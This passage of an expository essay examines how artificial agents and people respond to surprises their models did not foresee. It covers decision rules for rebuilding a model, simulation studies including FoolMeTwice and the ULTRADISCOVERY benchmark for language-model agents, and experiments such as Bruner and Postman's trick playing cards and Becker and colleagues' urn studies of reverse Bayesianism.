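Replacing the prior can also waste what the agent has learned. Suppose it has drawn 300 balls and two-thirds were red. Its estimate of the share of red balls has a standard error (the typical distance from the truth) of about 2.7 percentage points. If it discards those draws, its standard error will still be about 8.6 points after 30 new ones. If somebody has swapped the balls, the agent loses nothing by discarding the old draws, which would only mislead it. But it has to decide before it knows whether the balls were swapped.

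### Whether to build now or wait

A simple rule can weigh these costs against the benefit of a better model. The rule and figures below are a constructed illustration, not a result from the literature. Build the new model when

$$p\times g\times T>C$$

where *p* is the probability that the surprise marks something lasting, *g* is the gain per period from having the new model if it does, *T* is the number of periods left, and *C* is the cost of building.

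Suppose the onlooker who initially gave odds of 1 to 1000 that a fifth of the balls were green bets on the draws. A betting strategy that allows for green balls would take $50 worth of work to develop. It would earn an extra $2 per draw if there are green balls and nothing extra otherwise. The agent then reports green twice in a row.

| | After the first green report | After the second |
|---|---|---|
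| Probability of green balls (*p*) | 0.026 | 0.42 |
| Gain per draw (*g*) | $2 | $2 |
| Draws left (*T*) | 100 | 99 |
| Expected gain | $5 | $83 |
| Cost (*C*) | $50 | $50 |
| Build? | No | Yes |

The second report passes the test even though the onlooker still thinks there are probably no green balls. With only 20 draws left, the expected gain would be $17 and the strategy wouldn't be worth developing. It also wouldn't be worth developing if bad light made misreadings come in runs, because the second report would then raise the probability of green balls to only about 5 per cent and the expected gain to about $10.

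This rule compares building now with never building, but the onlooker could also wait for more evidence. After the second report, building at once has an expected profit of about $33, so it is better than never building. But waiting for a third green report, and giving up if none comes within 15 draws, has a higher expected profit of about $54, because the onlooker will usually avoid spending $50 on a useless strategy.

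Delay also costs the onlooker money, at first an average of 84 cents per draw (the 42 per cent chance of green balls multiplied by $2). If the strategy cost $6 to develop instead of $50, the first report would still fail the test, but after the second, building at once would be worth about $77 and waiting about $74. The loss from delay can be much larger when the old model leads to harmful actions. The governor who paid for dead cobras was 3 units of utility worse off for every period he kept the bounty. Waiting is also pointless if no evidence will arrive, as with the tribe that never skips its ritual.

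An agent without the concept of green could hardly apply the rule, because it would have little basis for estimating how much it would gain from a better model. Making these estimates also takes effort, and Binmore notes that there is no formal model of how people should allocate their limited capacity for thinking. The gains and the effort are easier to measure in simulations with artificial agents, where the designer knows the true model and can count the resources each response uses.

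## Tests with artificial agents

A researcher who builds both a simulated world and an agent can deliberately leave something out of the agent's model. When the omission surprises the agent, the researcher knows what happened and can measure how well the agent copes, for instance by comparing it with an agent whose model is complete. Researchers have tested versions of all three responses this way but have rarely compared them with one another. How well a response works depends heavily on what the researcher left out.

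### Learning a missing rule

In *Learning Unknown Event Models*, Molineaux and Aha (2014) tested an early example, an agent called FoolMeTwice, in two simulated worlds. In MudWorld, a robot crosses a grid of 36 squares, each with a 40 per cent chance of being muddy. Mud halves the robot's speed, but the robot's model doesn't include this effect. The robot can't see mud, but it gets a signal whenever it enters a square next to a muddy one. In Satellites, three satellites have to photograph five targets. Photographing a very bright object breaks the lens, and a repair takes ten times as long as turning the satellite. The model omits this danger, but bright objects cause a visible flare when a satellite calibrates its instruments.

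When something unexpected happens, FoolMeTwice first searches for a history of known events and hidden starting conditions that fits all its observations. Each change to the history adds a penalty of 1 point, while assuming an unknown event adds 10, so the agent chooses nine ordinary changes over one unknown event. If the history with the lowest penalty still contains an unknown event, the agent searches for conditions that held when the event may have happened and never held at other times. It adds the resulting rule to its model and keeps the rest. It can later drop a learned rule that conflicts with its observations, for a penalty of 5 points.

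Molineaux and Aha trained the agent on five scenarios and tested it on 25 others, repeating this ten times in each world. In both worlds, the training closed more than 90 per cent of the gap in completion time between plans made with the original model and plans made with a complete one. A single training scenario produced a significant improvement. But the faster plans sometimes took more computing. In Satellites, the agent's running time rose at first because the early rules were slow to compute.

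The agent can make two kinds of mistake. If its search runs out of time or depth, it may assume an unknown event when a known one would have explained the surprise. If its observations are ambiguous, it may find a false explanation among known events and miss the chance to learn. Lowering the 10-point penalty for assuming an unknown event would make the first mistake more common and the second rarer.

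FoolMeTwice builds its rules from terms it already has, so it learns new links between them rather than new concepts. Its discoveries resemble the finding that water bowls were linked to yellow fever in Panama.

### Adding a concept that somebody else supplies

An agent that lacks a concept may need to get it from someone else. In *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning*, Innes, Lascarides and colleagues (2018) imagine a barley farmer who chooses the seed and fertiliser that seem best but still gets deformed crops. A neighbour explains that a fungus spreads in hot weather and that fungicide protects against it. The farmer has to add a variable (fungus) and an action (applying fungicide), then work out how they affect the harvest.

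The agent follows two main principles when it revises its model. It adds variables and links between them only when the evidence justifies them (*Minimality*), and it changes its set of hypotheses as little as possible (*Conservativity*). The revised model must also allow for everything the evidence has shown to be possible. In randomly generated decision problems, the agent learned the best policy even when it started out unaware of variables that mattered. An agent whose model could leave out possibilities it had already seen did worse.

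The farmer can't go back and check which of its earlier crops had fungus, so its old records lack a value for the new variable. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) addresses this problem in longer tasks, where each action affects the situation the agent faces next. The agent discards its old records but uses the posterior probabilities it learned from them, about which variables affect which, as part of the prior for the enlarged model.

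Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the farmer was 90 per cent sure that fertiliser affects yield, and gives any new link a starting probability of 10 per cent. Once it hears of fungus, it can divide its probabilities like this:

| | Fungus doesn't affect yield | Fungus affects yield | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fertiliser affects yield | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Fertiliser doesn't affect yield | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

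The old odds of nine to one stay the same, as reverse Bayesianism requires, and the low starting probability for new links favours simple models. In Innes and Lascarides's simulations, agents that conserved information in this general way reached good behaviour sooner.

These results depend on an expert who knows the whole problem, never makes a mistake and wants to help. The expert interrupts only when the agent is doing badly enough, and says that another action would have been better. In the 2018 study, the agent also starts with an incomplete set of variables but no wrong ones, so it may have to revise links and rewards but never has to discard a variable. The simulations therefore test how an agent should fit a good new concept into its model, but not how it would find one or recognise a bad one.

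### A provisional value for an unknown state

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, propose a simple way for a reinforcement learner, an agent that learns from rewards, to handle an unfamiliar state without a teacher. The agent estimates each known state's *value*, the total reward it can expect from there on. When it enters a state it was unaware of, it assigns that state the average value of the known ones. If the known states are worth 2, 4 and 9, for example, the new one starts at 5. The agent then corrects this estimate through experience.

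Zhu and colleagues evaluate this rule with proofs instead of simulations. They measure *regret*, the total reward the agent loses compared with an agent that follows the best policy from the start. Suppose the agent plays *T* episodes of *H* steps each, in a world with *S* states and *A* actions. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, its regret is, with high probability, at most

$$\sqrt{H^3SAT}+H^4SA+H^2S\sqrt{T}$$

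The first two terms are the bound for the same learning method when the agent knows every state in advance, so the third is what starting out unaware adds to the bound. It grows with the square root of *T*, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The bounds on computing time, *H*(*S* + *A*)*T*, and on memory, *HS*²*A*, are the same as for the method that starts with a complete list of states.

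The third term can still be much larger than the first. It is no larger only if there are at least *H* × *S* actions. With 10 steps, 100 states and 4 actions, it is about 16 times as large, and the agent would need 1,000 actions for the two to be equal. These are upper limits, so the actual loss may be much smaller.

The proof also relies on two strong assumptions about the world. One is that undiscovered states are very unlikely to be worth more than the average known state. This makes the average an optimistic guess at an undiscovered state's value, which encourages the agent to explore. Zhu and colleagues show that scaling the guess down could invalidate the proof. The other assumption is that any action in any state has some chance of leading to every other state. This chance must be high enough that the agent probably discovers the whole world within the first √*T* episodes, for example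 the first 100 out of 10,000. The tribe that never skips its ritual could not exist in such a world, because it would soon have seen a sunrise without the ritual by chance.

### Rejecting the surprising observation

The agents described so far assume that the surprising observation is accurate. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, test agents that assume it is inaccurate, using simulated driving and robot navigation. These agents have a *world model*, here a neural network that predicts what the agent will sense next. Surprise is the difference between the model's estimates of the situation before and after it takes in new sensor data. An agent with several sensors looks for the combination that produces the least surprise and ignores the remaining sensors.

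The researchers corrupted the sensor data with glare, random noise, delays and other faults, without telling the agent which sensors had failed. In three driving tasks, they disabled up to five sensors but always left at least one working. The ordinary agent's score often fell to around zero or below as more sensors failed, while the score of the agent that ignored surprising sensors usually declined only mildly.

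An agent with a single camera has no other sensor to use, so it rejects an image if the model's reconstruction error is five standard deviations above normal, and acts on its own prediction until an acceptable image arrives. In a four-lane driving task, this agent scored higher than three alternatives under every type of corruption. The researchers also tested the idea on Cosmos, a video-generation model. When they corrupted 75 per cent of the input video, rejecting surprising frames raised the average quality score from 0.755 to 0.810.

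Ortoleva's agent doubts its model when an observation is too surprising. This agent instead distrusts its camera, which worked here because the researchers had corrupted the images.

The supplement to *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* also reports tests with genuinely new events. In a survival game, the researchers reprogrammed some cows to attack the player like zombies. Ignoring the most surprising of six views of the game raised the agent's score, although the researchers treat this result as tentative. In a driving test meant to represent an unfamiliar event, such as an accident or a blocked road, an agent with no special response failed every time. An agent instructed to respond cautiously, for instance by pulling over, failed 63 per cent of the time. Adding the rejection method reduced the failure rate to 8 per cent.

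The rejection method kept the strange images from disrupting the car's internal state, which helped the car carry out a safe response that its designers had chosen. The car learned nothing about blocked roads. That may be enough for an emergency, but if the road layout had changed permanently, the car might keep rejecting accurate images while its predictions got worse.

### When old knowledge stops helping

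In Edwin Abbott's novel *Flatland*, an inhabitant of a two-dimensional world discovers a third dimension. *When New Experience Leads to New Knowledge* (Ongchoco, Davis and colleagues, 2024) uses a computer version of this story to measure how useful old knowledge is after such a discovery. The agent moves around a 10 × 10 grid that contains one of four rectangles. It sees the rectangle only edge-on, as a line, and has to work out which one it is. Each move carries a small penalty, and the agent has one guess, which earns 2,000 points if correct and loses 1,000 if wrong.

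After the agent has learned a good policy, the researchers either enlarge the grid to 12 × 12 or let the agent jump and see the rectangle from above. They then compare an agent that starts with the old policy with one that starts with a scrambled version of it, which contains the same amount of information, none of it useful. The table shows the computing time each agent needed to find a new policy, averaged over 1,000 runs.

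| Change | With the old policy | With the scrambled policy |
|---|---|---|
| Larger grid | 8.35 seconds | 73.05 seconds |
| Third dimension | 6.70 seconds | 6.78 seconds |

The old policy made learning almost nine times as fast in the larger grid but made no reliable difference in three dimensions. Ongchoco and colleagues propose this lack of advantage as the signature of a *transformative* experience. People in a separate survey also judged that a third dimension would be harder for a Flatlander to imagine than a larger plane.

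Starting from scratch took little effort in this case, because an agent that can look down from above hardly needs a strategy. Old knowledge can thus lose its value even when the knowledge that replaces it is easy to learn. An agent that kept its old policy because it had put so much effort into it would have missed the easier solution.

The number of added states is also a poor predictor of how much an agent has to relearn. Most of the old policy remained useful in the larger grid, even though the grid had new states. The researchers had included an upper layer from the start but made it inaccessible, so opening the third dimension added no states, yet it made the old policy worthless. The experiment doesn't show how an agent would discover the third dimension, because the program receives a full description of the new world's rules. The computing time covers only the search for a good policy.

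### Changing the terms of the explanation

*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, divides the abilities of world models into three levels. Systems at the highest level revise the model itself when it keeps failing in ways that better planning can't fix. *ULTRADISCOVERY* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated world of the same name that tests whether agents built on language models can do this when the revision requires new terms.

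The world contains 36 objects in five domains, including feeding machines, printers and signal beacons. The agent first learns a theory in which every object is a separate individual that works at its own rate. The theory predicts the first five objects exactly. It fails elsewhere because objects that share a hidden label are a single individual, which can act through only one of them at a time.

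Each domain shows a different symptom of this. Adding a feeder doesn't increase the number of feedings per clock tick. Two distant printers never run at the same moment. One beacon is silent exactly when another answers. An agent can explain these facts separately, by a limited food supply, a shared power source and interference between radio channels, but only the hidden individuals explain all three. The whole world also stalls every 24 ticks, because scheduled maintenance has merged the 36 objects into nine individuals.

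An agent normally has 200 actions, such as moving, reading an instrument or altering an object. It keeps notes, and at the end it must predict three numbers that will result from an intervention it hasn't seen. Li and colleagues also score its progress towards the hidden law, using eighteen findings. A finding counts only if the agent's actions produced the evidence and its notes state what follows from it. They also check the notes for three changes to the taught theory: dropping the rule that each object is a separate individual, postulating the hidden label, and rewriting the laws in terms of labels and turns. The evidence for each change is *complete* when the agent has the evidence for three particular findings from different parts of the world. Another language model judges the notes, and its verdicts on what they state closely match those of three human experts.

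Li and colleagues tested eleven language models in the world, each in a basic program that passes on observations and keeps the notes. They also tested Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra in their makers' own software, Claude Code and Codex. The table shows how often the notes stated each change when the agent had to find it without help.

| Change to the taught theory | Eleven models (average) | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
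|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the rule of separate individuals | 46% | 8 of 8 episodes | 8 of 8 episodes |
| Postulate a hidden label | 0% | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Rewrite the laws in new variables | 0% | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The agents were much better at rejecting the old theory than at building a new one. Ortoleva's theory doesn't address how an agent builds a new theory, because it gives the agent a list of other priors in advance.

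The agents also rarely had the evidence that the designers thought a new theory needed. Of the 512 episodes with the eleven models, some of which gave the agents help, only 11 contained complete evidence for any of the three changes. The agent stated the change in 6 of those 11. Most agents that dropped the taught rule must therefore have done so on partial evidence. This may be reasonable, since one clear failure can refute a rule, whereas a replacement has to fit observations from several domains. Among the unaided agents, all those with complete evidence against the old rule dropped it, but none with complete evidence for either of the other changes made that change.

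The budget doesn't explain the shortage of evidence, because a scripted sequence of 39 actions collects all the readings needed for the final prediction. Even when Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the whole record in a single prompt, it never predicted all three numbers correctly in 30 attempts in each version of the world.

In some episodes, the researchers helped the agents by giving them a document that described the hidden law in general terms. When the evidence stayed scattered across the domains, the document tripled the number of interventions, from 5.0 to 14.8 per episode. Averaged over all conditions, however, it added only about one of the eighteen findings. With the document, the agents' notes stated an average of 2.2 of the three changes, but only 3 of 261 episodes contained complete evidence for any of them. The agents had mostly adopted the document's new terms without establishing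 that they fitted the world. In other episodes, the researchers gathered readings from different domains into transcripts, which added about half a finding.

Prompting the agents to think of rival explanations and test them also had little effect on what they discovered. It reduced episodes without any intervention from 18 of 39 to 5 of 39, but added only about a quarter of a finding, an effect too small to distinguish from zero.

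No system predicted all three numbers correctly within 200 actions. With 600 actions, Claude Fable 5.1 did so once, when it had both the document and the transcripts. The two systems run in their makers' software also made more than seven findings per episode, compared with 3.5 for the eleven models on the same versions of the world. Both the model and the software differed, so the comparison can't show which caused the higher number of findings.

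### What the designer decides in advance

The designer of a test decides how often a surprise is real, and this can determine which response scores better. Suppose that an agent loses 10 points for ignoring a real change and 2 for treating an error as a real change. If a fraction *p* of surprises are real, the agent loses an average of 10*p* points per surprise by ignoring them all and 2(1 − *p*) by accepting them all. Ignoring them is better when *p* is below one in six. In Zollicoffer and colleagues' main tests, every surprise was a fault, so *p* was zero. In FoolMeTwice's two worlds, observations were reliable, and the model left out a real event. An agent can't learn from either study what *p* is in an environment that nobody designed.

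Designers also make sure there is something to find and a way to find it. The mud gives off a signal, the farmer has a neighbour who understands fungus, and 39 actions are enough to collect the readings in ULTRADISCOVERY. Someone investigating cholera before 1883 could not be sure of either. Finding the missing concept might have taken one more experiment, or it might have required instruments that did not exist. An agent in that position has to decide when to stop looking, and none of these tests measures how well it does that.

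A list of correct findings can also penalise a good explanation that the designers didn't think of. Li and colleagues try to avoid this by accepting any wording that plays the right role and by scoring the final prediction separately. This proved useful because Claude Fable 5.1 made its one exact prediction without evidence for one of the five findings on the designers' intended route. When nobody knows the true model, people can judge a new explanation only by such predictions, which may take years to test.

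It is also hard to know which ideas a language model lacks. Li and colleagues can keep the hidden label out of the instructions, but the model's training data may have included the idea of one individual with many bodies. Their test therefore shows whether an agent applies such an idea to this world, not whether it can invent one. They have not yet tested people in the same world, so nobody knows whether complete evidence in 11 of 512 episodes is low by human standards.

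## Experiments on how people respond

Surprising people in a controlled way is hard because an experimenter can't delete a rule from a person's model, as a programmer can with an artificial agent. Participants arrive with a lifetime of beliefs about playing cards, urns and experimenters, and researchers have to infer which possibilities participants had in mind from their reports and choices. This also makes it hard to tell afterwards whether participants reinterpreted the surprise, added something to their model or replaced it.

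### Seeing a red six of spades

In the best-known experiment on reinterpretation, reported in *On the Perception of Incongruity*, Bruner and Postman (1949) flashed five playing cards, one at a time, to each of 28 students at Harvard and Radcliffe. Between one and four of the five had the wrong colour for their suit, such as a red six of spades or a black four of hearts. Each card appeared three times for 10 milliseconds, then three times for 30, and so on up to one second, until the student named it correctly twice in a row.

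Students recognised normal cards after 28 milliseconds on average and trick cards after 114. They had identified every normal card by 350 milliseconds, but only 89.7 per cent of the trick cards by one second.

Of the 28 students, 27 reported a trick card as a normal one before they got it right. Some called the red six of spades a six of spades, ignoring its colour, and others called it a six of hearts, ignoring its shape. Half of the students compromised on at least one red trick card, reporting it as purple, brown or "rusty black". Another compromise was to report a black six of clubs lit by red light, which resembles the auxiliary assumptions that scientists blame for failed predictions. Sixteen students became confused at some point, and one was no longer sure what a spade looked like.

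Earlier surprises made later ones easier to see. Students who had seen no other card needed 360 milliseconds to recognise a trick card. After one trick card they needed 230, and after two or three only 84. Practice with the equipment doesn't seem to explain this, because students who had seen only normal cards needed 420 for their first trick card. Bruner and Postman admit, though, that their design did not fully separate practice from expectation.

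They concluded that people resist perceiving what they don't expect. But a viewer who followed Bayes' rule, with no such resistance, would also be slow to recognise a trick card (one printed in the wrong colour). Suppose the viewer clearly sees the shape of a spade, thinks 1 card in 10,000 is a trick card, and sees colours correctly in 95 per cent of brief glimpses. Each glimpse of red multiplies the odds that the card is a trick card by 19 (0.95 divided by 0.05). If errors are independent, the odds are still slightly against a trick card after three glimpses, and 13 to 1 in favour after four. A viewer who has already seen several trick cards, and now expects one half the time, needs only one glimpse to reach 19 to 1.

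This calculation fits the delay and its decline with experience, but not the most stubborn students. In six cases, a student gave the same kind of wrong answer more than 50 times, at exposures up to the full second, and never recognised the card. Independent errors can't plausibly explain that. Bruner and Postman suggest that a guess becomes fixed after a little confirmation, which a spade's partial resemblance to a heart could provide.

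FORRT's *On the Perception of Incongruity*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication, by Horner and Tung in 2011, with a mixed outcome. It quotes their finding as "inconsistent with an interpretation of resistance to incongruities". The original study is therefore better evidence that people first see what they expect than that they defend themselves against the unexpected.

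### Hiding an outcome without lying about it

The students knew about red cards and spades; they just didn't expect a spade to be red. To study how people add possibilities to a model, an experimenter has to keep participants from thinking of some outcome. Asking "How likely is a green ball?" would make them think of it, and so would warning them that something is missing. But telling participants that nothing is missing and then paying them according to a hidden outcome would deceive them.

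Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2025), in *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events*, handled this problem differently in two conditions, which a 2022 draft describes in detail. In one, they truthfully told participants that an urn held "two and only two prizes". They then secretly made the draw that would settle payments for the first part, and only afterward brought out a second urn with a new prize. In the other condition, the new prize could affect those payments, so the researchers warned participants that balls with new values might be added. They used styrofoam balls and opaque boxes so that nobody could judge the number of balls from the sound.

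Ma and Schipper (2017), in *Does Exposure to Unawareness Affect Risk Preferences?*, hid some lottery outcomes from participants by giving relative likelihoods instead of probabilities. One lottery paid $0, $8, $14, $20 or $25, with likelihoods in the ratio 6 : 6 : 12 : 12 : 1. Some participants at first saw only the last three amounts. Descriptions such as "twelve times as likely as $25" concealed the omission, whereas probabilities would have added up to only 68 per cent, which an attentive participant would have noticed. The visible amounts had an average payout of $17.32, compared with $13.00 for the whole lottery. Participants who chose the lottery and drew a hidden amount saw a message beginning "Surprise!", and that amount then stayed on the screen.

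Every statement in the instructions was true, and Ma and Schipper distinguish withholding information from lying. They concede that they withheld an unusual amount and that participants might mistrust later instructions, so they planned to exclude these participants from future experiments.

*Unawareness and risk taking* (Araujo and Piermont, 2023) used a puzzle whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, so the experimenters did not have to hide anything. Participants could immediately recognize a correct solution even if it had never occurred to them.

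None of these methods removes a concept that participants already have. Everyone in Ma and Schipper's laboratory knew what winning nothing meant but had no reason to think of it as a possible result of this lottery. The studies therefore provide little evidence about how people respond to an entirely new concept.

### Whether the old ratios survive

Becker and colleagues' first experiment tested reverse Bayesianism. The 344 participants, students in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe, watched 20 draws from an urn with 24 balls worth 80 tokens each and 36 worth 190. They estimated the probability of each prize and named the lowest price at which they would sell a draw from the urn. The researchers then added 15 balls from a second urn, worth either 15 or 375 tokens each, and asked the same questions again. Participants knew that the second urn contained no balls of the old kinds.

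The ratio of 80s to 190s in the urn was 0.67 before and after. The table shows how much the participants' own ratios changed. The *Bayes factor* measures how many times better the data fit "no change" than an alternative in which the ratio changes.

| Condition | New prize | Participants | Average change in ratio (size) | Kept the ratio exactly | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced | 15 | 75 | 0.007 | 23 | 14.8 |
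| Unannounced | 375 | 75 | 0.039 | 12 | 6.6 |
| Forewarned | 15 | 93 | 0.016 | 23 | 9.7 |
| Forewarned | 375 | 100 | 0.007 | 10 | 16.4 |

In response to the new balls, participants lowered their estimates for the old prizes by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points, but the ratios between those estimates barely changed. This also suggests that they didn't simply subtract the same number of points from each estimate. Subtracting 10 points from estimates of 40 and 60 per cent, for example, would have lowered the ratio from 0.67 to 0.60, a bigger change than the average in any group.

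The rule describes the groups better than the individuals, since only 68 of 343 people kept their ratio exactly. Most of the others shifted it slightly, and in three of the four groups the shifts were about equally common in both directions. In the fourth group, whose members were forewarned and saw the high prize, 61 people shifted one way and 29 the other. That imbalance is statistically significant, although the shifts were small.

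The experiment also tested whether people use a catch-all, meaning some probability set aside for unknown prizes. Participants' estimates didn't have to add up to 100 per cent, so any shortfall could represent such prizes. Before the surprise, the estimates of 327 of the 344 participants added up to exactly 100 per cent, including 182 of the 193 who had been told that new prizes might come. Yet the forewarned participants wanted about 135 to 138 tokens for a draw, compared with about 110 for the others. The draft's explanation is that they hoped for something better. If so, the possibility of unknown prizes affected their prices but not their stated probabilities, perhaps because people feel that percentages ought to add up to 100. According to the team's 2023 conference slides, sellers tend to ask more for uncertain prospects in any case.

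In a second experiment, researchers asked directly about colours not yet seen. 174 students at Warwick drew 30 marbles from each of four virtual urns and, after every draw, estimated the share of each colour seen so far and of "any other possible color". Their estimate for other colours fell as they drew more marbles, but about a third of the students still expected a new colour after the last draw. The old ratios again showed no significant change once the researchers corrected for running many tests.

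Some of that stability came from participants not updating their estimates. When a fourth colour appeared in one of the urns, they kept the ratio between two old colours in 179 of 490 comparisons, but in 108 of those they had left every estimate unchanged. The software had a button that filled in the previous answers, which may have encouraged this. Participants also made a mistake known as *unpacking*, which is giving a category more probability when it is divided into parts. After a new colour appeared, they gave it and the remaining unknown colours a higher total probability than they had given "any other" colour before.

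### Whether attitudes to risk survive

Karni and Vierø's axioms imply that hearing of new outcomes doesn't change how people rank gambles over old ones. Ma and Schipper tested a related prediction, that experience with hidden outcomes doesn't affect people's willingness to take an ordinary gamble. Their 437 participants at the University of California, Davis, made 16 choices between a lottery and a sure payment of $9.00 to $16.50. They then made 16 choices involving a second lottery before repeating the first 16.

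Only the middle phase differed between groups. One group saw the whole second lottery. Three others saw it with two outcomes missing. The first of these did not know that any were missing, the second knew that exactly two were, and the third knew only that some were. A fifth group saw every amount but not the likelihoods of the two lowest. In the last phase, the average sure payment that participants considered as good as the lottery differed by at most 73 cents between groups, and none of the differences was significant.

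Schipper had expected the opposite. He and Ma call their test weak because it used one lottery and a surprise far milder than living through a war or a financial crisis. The measurements were also noisy, since only about a third of participants chose consistently in both the first and last phases. The rest switched back and forth as the sure payment rose. Among the consistent participants, the fifth group did change significantly, but the three groups with hidden outcomes did not.

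An earlier experiment by Mengel, Tsakas and Vostroknutov (2015), *Past experience of uncertainty affects risk aversion*, found that people took fewer risks after dealing with lotteries they had very incomplete information about. Ma and Schipper suspect that the design produced this result. The early lotteries had seven outcomes, some hidden, and the later ones had two, so participants may have suspected that the later lotteries had hidden outcomes too.

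Araujo and Piermont's results support the same conclusion. Their registration, *Unawareness and risk* (Augusto de Araujo and Piermont, 2019), describes an online study with a planned sample of 650. Participants chose how much to stake on a gamble with an even chance of tripling the stake or losing it. Some read a description of the odds as a coin flip, and others read one that used elements of the puzzle they had just worked on. Greater exposure to unawareness did not by itself change how much risk people took. But participants with more exposure were more cautious when the description used the puzzle's terms than when it used a coin flip, a difference that did not appear in the control group.

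This caution could come from a change in beliefs rather than in taste for risk. At even odds, each dollar staked returns $1.50 on average. But a participant who has just overlooked several solutions might think there is a 1/5 chance that they have also misunderstood the gamble and will lose. That lowers their expected return to $1.20, so a smaller stake makes sense. The axiom only covers gambles whose odds the agent accepts, so this result may not contradict it. To find out, an experimenter would need to measure how much participants trusted the stated odds.

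### Revising an old state or forming a new one

Animals face a similar choice when a familiar signal stops predicting what it used to. A rat that has learned to fear a tone followed by a shock will gradually stop freezing if the tone comes without the shock. The fear often returns weeks later, which suggests that the rat never unlearned the old association. One explanation is that the rat infers a hidden situation, or *latent cause*, behind what it observes. When the shocks stop suddenly, it would assign the harmless tones to a new latent cause and keep what it learned about the old one.

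Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2013) tested this with rats in *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*. Shocks stopped abruptly for one group, became gradually rarer for another, and became more frequent before stopping for a third. Fear returned after the abrupt stop but not after the gradual decline.

A made-up example shows why the pace could matter. Suppose the rat expects a shock after 95 per cent of tones in the old situation and after half of them in an unfamiliar one, and starts with odds of 1 to 9 that the situation is new. One tone without a shock multiplies those odds by 10 (0.5 divided by 0.05), which makes a new situation slightly more likely than not. If shocks have gradually become less frequent and the rat's expectation has already dropped to 60 per cent, the same tone multiplies the odds by only 1.25, and each tone followed by a shock lowers the odds again. The rat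 therefore keeps lowering its expectation of shock in the old situation until little fear is left. Latent-cause models often take the starting probability of a new cause from the Chinese restaurant process.

Adding a state protects old knowledge. Reverse Bayesianism treats this as an advantage, but it would be a disadvantage for a patient with a phobia, because the protected knowledge is the fear. The experiment can't show directly what the rats inferred, because researchers observe only how much the rats freeze.

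People learning how several things affect one another have far more alternatives to consider. There are 543 ways to link four variables by cause and effect without loops, and 29,281 ways to link five. In *Formalizing Neurath's Ship* (2017), Bramley, Dayan and colleagues studied people who learned such systems by intervening on them. The title comes from the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea, plank by plank. According to the study, as quoted by Halpern and colleagues, people "maintain only a single hypothesis about the global causal model" and update it by making local changes, such as adding a cause or reversing an arrow.

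With four variables, a learner who changes one link at a time has at most 12 alternatives to compare instead of 542, because there are six pairs and each can be unlinked or linked in either direction. But the learner can get stuck with a model that no single change improves, even though changing two links together would. The learner also doesn't assign probabilities to rival models, so there is nothing for the ratio rule to preserve. Halpern and colleagues can represent this learner in their theory as an agent that is certain of one model after each observation.

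### When the urn itself may have changed

Becker and colleagues' first two experiments left the old part of the world unchanged, so someone who didn't think about the old prizes at all could look like a perfect reverse Bayesian. Becker (2023) acknowledges that the rule's prediction was "indistinguishable from a null result" in *Elicitation of beliefs in light of decision environment changes*, the registration of the team's follow-up.

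In the follow-up, 241 participants drew 40 marbles from each of three virtual urns, whose contents might change after the 30th, 20th or 10th draw. All participants knew when a change became possible, and half also knew that a changed urn would always contain five equally common colours. The 2025 paper presumably draws on this experiment. It reports that when such a change is possible, people eventually replace their model of the old urn with a completely different one.

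This is the closest these experiments come to paradigm change, but it doesn't show that people test and reject their models as Ortoleva's agent does. The participants had heard in advance that the urn might change, so they could have reached the new view by conditionalization. Separating the two explanations would require looking at how beliefs change from draw to draw.

Suppose a participant thinks the old urn is 60 per cent red, 30 per cent blue and 10 per cent other colours, while the changed urn would be 20 per cent red, 20 per cent blue and 60 per cent other colours. The participant gives the change a probability of 5 per cent, then draws colours other than red or blue several times in a row. The table compares three ways of responding. The hypothesis tester uses a 5 per cent threshold to test the old model against all the draws since the change became possible.

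| Other colours drawn in a row | Averages both models by Bayes' rule | Tests one model at a time | Always keeps the old ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.97 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.83 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.12 | 1 | 2 |

Each number is the ratio of red to blue that a participant expects on the next draw. The Bayesian's ratio moves gradually towards 1, while the hypothesis tester's stays at 2 and then drops to 1 at once. Averaging over many participants could hide this difference, because hypothesis testers with different thresholds would switch at different times, so their average would also change gradually.

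### From what people do to what they should do

Participants in Becker and colleagues' experiment kept the old probability ratios in a case where nearly everyone in the philosophical debate thinks they should. Adding balls worth 375 tokens gives no evidence about whether balls worth 80 are rarer than those worth 190, so even Steele and Stefánsson would keep the ratio. They object to keeping it in cases like that of the cinema-goer and the thriller, where the new idea is relevant to an old question.

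An experimenter could build such a case, but the result wouldn't settle the dispute. If most participants raised their probability for a thriller, Steele and Stefánsson could say that the participants had reasoned well. A defender of reverse Bayesianism could answer that the participants had applied old evidence to a new distinction in a separate step, or that they had made a mistake. A common response isn't necessarily correct, since the Warwick students made the unpacking mistake in the same task in which they kept their ratios.

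When the experimenter filled the urn and knows the right answer, paying participants for accuracy can show which response earns more with that urn. But the experimenter also decided whether the old balls would stay, so a participant who kept the old ratio out of habit would do well in the first experiment and badly with a changed urn.

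## How scientists have responded to anomalies

The experimenters in these studies knew what they had hidden from their participants, but a scientist with a strange result has nobody to ask whether it comes from faulty equipment, an undiscovered object or a false theory. Historians can see how some of these cases turned out, and psychologists have observed laboratory meetings where researchers were still deciding what their results meant.

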